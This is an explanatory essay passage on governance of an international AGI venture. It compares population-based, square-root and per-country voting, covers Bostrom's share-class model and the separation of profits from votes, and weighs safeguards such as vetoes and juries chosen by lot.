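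| Rule | India and China together | MacAskill's nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by population | 34.8% | 9.3% |
| Square-root votes | About 9% | About 9% |
| One vote per country | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| MacAskill's equity split | 1.8%, plus any shares they buy | 67% |

The number of votes needed to pass a decision also affects each country's power. Machover, who supports Penrose's rule, gives a formula for the threshold at which countries' power most closely matches their votes:

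threshold = ½ × (1 + √(sum of the squares of all countries' vote shares))

The threshold came to 61.6% for the European Union's 27 members in 2007, and would be about 56% for the whole world. Machover thinks that a somewhat higher or lower threshold would do nearly as well, and that governments care most about being able to block proposals. A higher threshold makes blocking easier, but he warns that at about 73% in the EU, the chance of passing anything would be dangerously small.

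The EU has come closest to adopting square-root voting. In *Voting in the European Union* (2004), the Polish scientists Życzkowski and Słomczyński proposed it, with a 62% threshold, for the Council, where governments vote on EU laws. Poland argued for the plan at a summit in June 2007 but found almost no support.

### Do people vote like coins?

Penrose's calculation depends on people voting independently, with equal chances of voting either way. If Indians did that, almost every national vote would finish between 49.997% and 50.003%. Real elections are rarely that close, because a recession or a scandal moves millions of voters in the same direction.

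Gelman and his co-authors tested the square-root rule against election results. If people voted as if by tossing coins, the winner's percentage margin would shrink with the square root of the number of voters. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins were only slightly smaller in large states than in small ones. The results were similar for Congress, state legislatures and European national elections. The chance of casting a decisive vote fell roughly with the 0.9 power of the number of voters, which is much closer to simple proportion than to a square root. The researchers concluded that allocating votes in proportion to population is "basically fair".

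They also tested their explanation with a simulation. They removed the national swing from each presidential election, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random into imaginary states. With national and regional swings gone, the margins followed the square-root rule almost exactly. This is good evidence that the coin-toss model goes wrong by leaving out shared swings in opinion.

The difference is large for India and New Zealand:

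| Rule | India's votes for each New Zealand vote | An Indian's influence compared with a New Zealander's, if people vote like coins | The same comparison, if influence follows the election data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | 1 | 1/17 | 1/159 |
| Square-root votes | 17 | Equal | About 1/10 |
| Votes by population | 279 | 17 times as much | 1.8 times as much |

Supporters of the rule reply that it isn't meant to predict elections. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) presents it as a measure of the power voters have because they are free to vote as they like. Voting habits change, and European voters may behave differently from American ones, so it makes sense not to base a treaty on old election results. But someone who knows nothing about future votes could, instead of treating each vote as a coin toss, assume that a country is as likely to split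 60 to 40 as 50 to 50, whatever its size. A person's chance of deciding the vote would then be inversely proportional to the country's population, and it would be fair to give countries votes in proportion to population.

A venture could avoid most of this dispute by letting governments split their votes. If 60% of Indians supported a decision, India would cast 60% of its votes for it and 40% against. If votes were allocated by population, each person would then have the same influence, and dissenting views in large countries would still count. But a government could report whatever split it liked without asking its people.

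### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom would let investors buy voting rights along with a share of the profits. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, sell shares to investors around the world, and operate under rules set by the host government, probably the United States. Investors from any one country might be able to buy up to about 20%. Bostrom hopes this would give rich and powerful people in many countries a reason to oppose a government that tried to seize a company, and that rivals would invest in it instead of racing it.

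Bostrom's company could have three classes of share, which would all receive profits. A Class A share would carry 1 vote, a Class B share 10, and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A. The other two could be open only to citizens of countries that agreed to rules for responsible AI, and the founders and other key parties could receive Class C. He gives the numbers only as an illustration, but they show how far profits and control can come apart. Suppose that out of every 100 shares, 90 are Class A, 9 are Class B and 1 is Class C:

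total votes = (90 × 1) + (9 × 10) + (1 × 1,000) = 1,180

The single Class C share receives 1% of the profits but has 85% of the votes, while the 90 Class A shares receive 90% of the profits but have less than 8% of the votes.

Under this model, people would have a stake in the company because they paid for it, and no one would be entitled to shares just for being a person. At $74, the middle of Anthropic's expected price range, one share would cost the farmer two months' income. Bostrom admits that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less if the American government or a private company built AGI. He adds that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them.

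Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership, and 0.96 if all Americans owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any. That is a reasonable argument against nationalisation, but an equal share for every person in the world would have a coefficient of 0. He rejects more inclusive plans because the people with power and money have little incentive to accept them, and because an international project could take too long to set up.

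Equal per-person ownership is compatible with Bostrom's proposal. He would like nonprofits that work for all of humanity to own a significant part of the company, and suggests that a UN-controlled fund might own some too. A trust could hold Class A shares for everyone on Earth, but someone would have to give it the shares or the money to buy them.

### Profits for everyone, votes for a few

Supporters of separating profits from votes can argue that it is safer. Bostrom thinks AI could improve too quickly for ordinary regulation to keep up, and compares the problem to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their judgement. Almost two hundred governments would struggle to agree in time on whether to stop a training run. Voters would also need to know what a model could do to decide sensibly whether to release it, but publicly describing how it might help with a weapon would itself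 be dangerous.

The states that build the AI would also have to agree, and the United States would almost certainly not join for 4.2% of the votes. It might be more willing to give away profits than votes. If it would let humanity own 10% of a $10 trillion venture without votes, but only 2% with them, each person's share would be worth $120 without votes and $24 with them. The farmer would probably be right to take the $120.

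But the safety argument also supports votes. The people who control the venture would earn more by releasing models early, while everyone would share the danger. The rest of the world could have a veto on a few decisions without helping to run the company. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop if enough countries withheld approval. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member a switch that could shut the data centres down. A misused veto would usually cause delay, which is less serious than a reckless release unless a less careful rival is close behind.

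People without votes could also lose money. Suppose the venture has 100 shares worth $100 billion each, and a trust holds 10 of them for humanity, worth $120 per person. The shareholders with votes then issue 100 new shares to themselves at $10 billion each. The company is now worth $11 trillion, so each of its 200 shares is worth $55 billion, and humanity's stake has fallen to $66 per person. If the new shares had sold for their full value, humanity would own a smaller percentage of a larger company, and its stake would still be worth $120 per person.

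Under the draft treaty that Forethought published, the members decide whether an outside country is still in good standing, and they can amend the treaty. A country could therefore lose its people's shares in a vote it had no part in. Under Bostrom's model, the host country could tax the profits before foreign shareholders received anything, which he acknowledges might lead other governments to prefer a treaty organisation.

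Ordinary companies show that voteless shares can work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has shares with ten votes, one vote and none, and the voteless ones usually trade at close to the price of those with one vote. That is only weak evidence that votes don't matter, because Alphabet's founders can outvote everyone else. Its shareholders can also sue in American courts, which the farmer couldn't afford to do. Votes don't guarantee payment either, since Alaskans elect the politicians who cut their dividend.

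A sensible compromise would give the holders of humanity's shares no say in daily business but a separate vote on anything that would reduce their stake or change its terms. Delaware law already gives a class of shareholders a similar right when a proposed charter change would harm that class in particular.

Someone would still have to cast that vote. Governments could do it, with the problems of block voting, or the trust could choose a jury of 1,000 shareholders by lot. Everyone on Earth would have the same chance of serving, about 1 in 8.3 million. An average jury would have 178 Indians, 170 people from China and 42 Americans, and about half of all juries would have no New Zealander. Some governments would try to tell their jurors how to vote, so the ballot would have to be secret.
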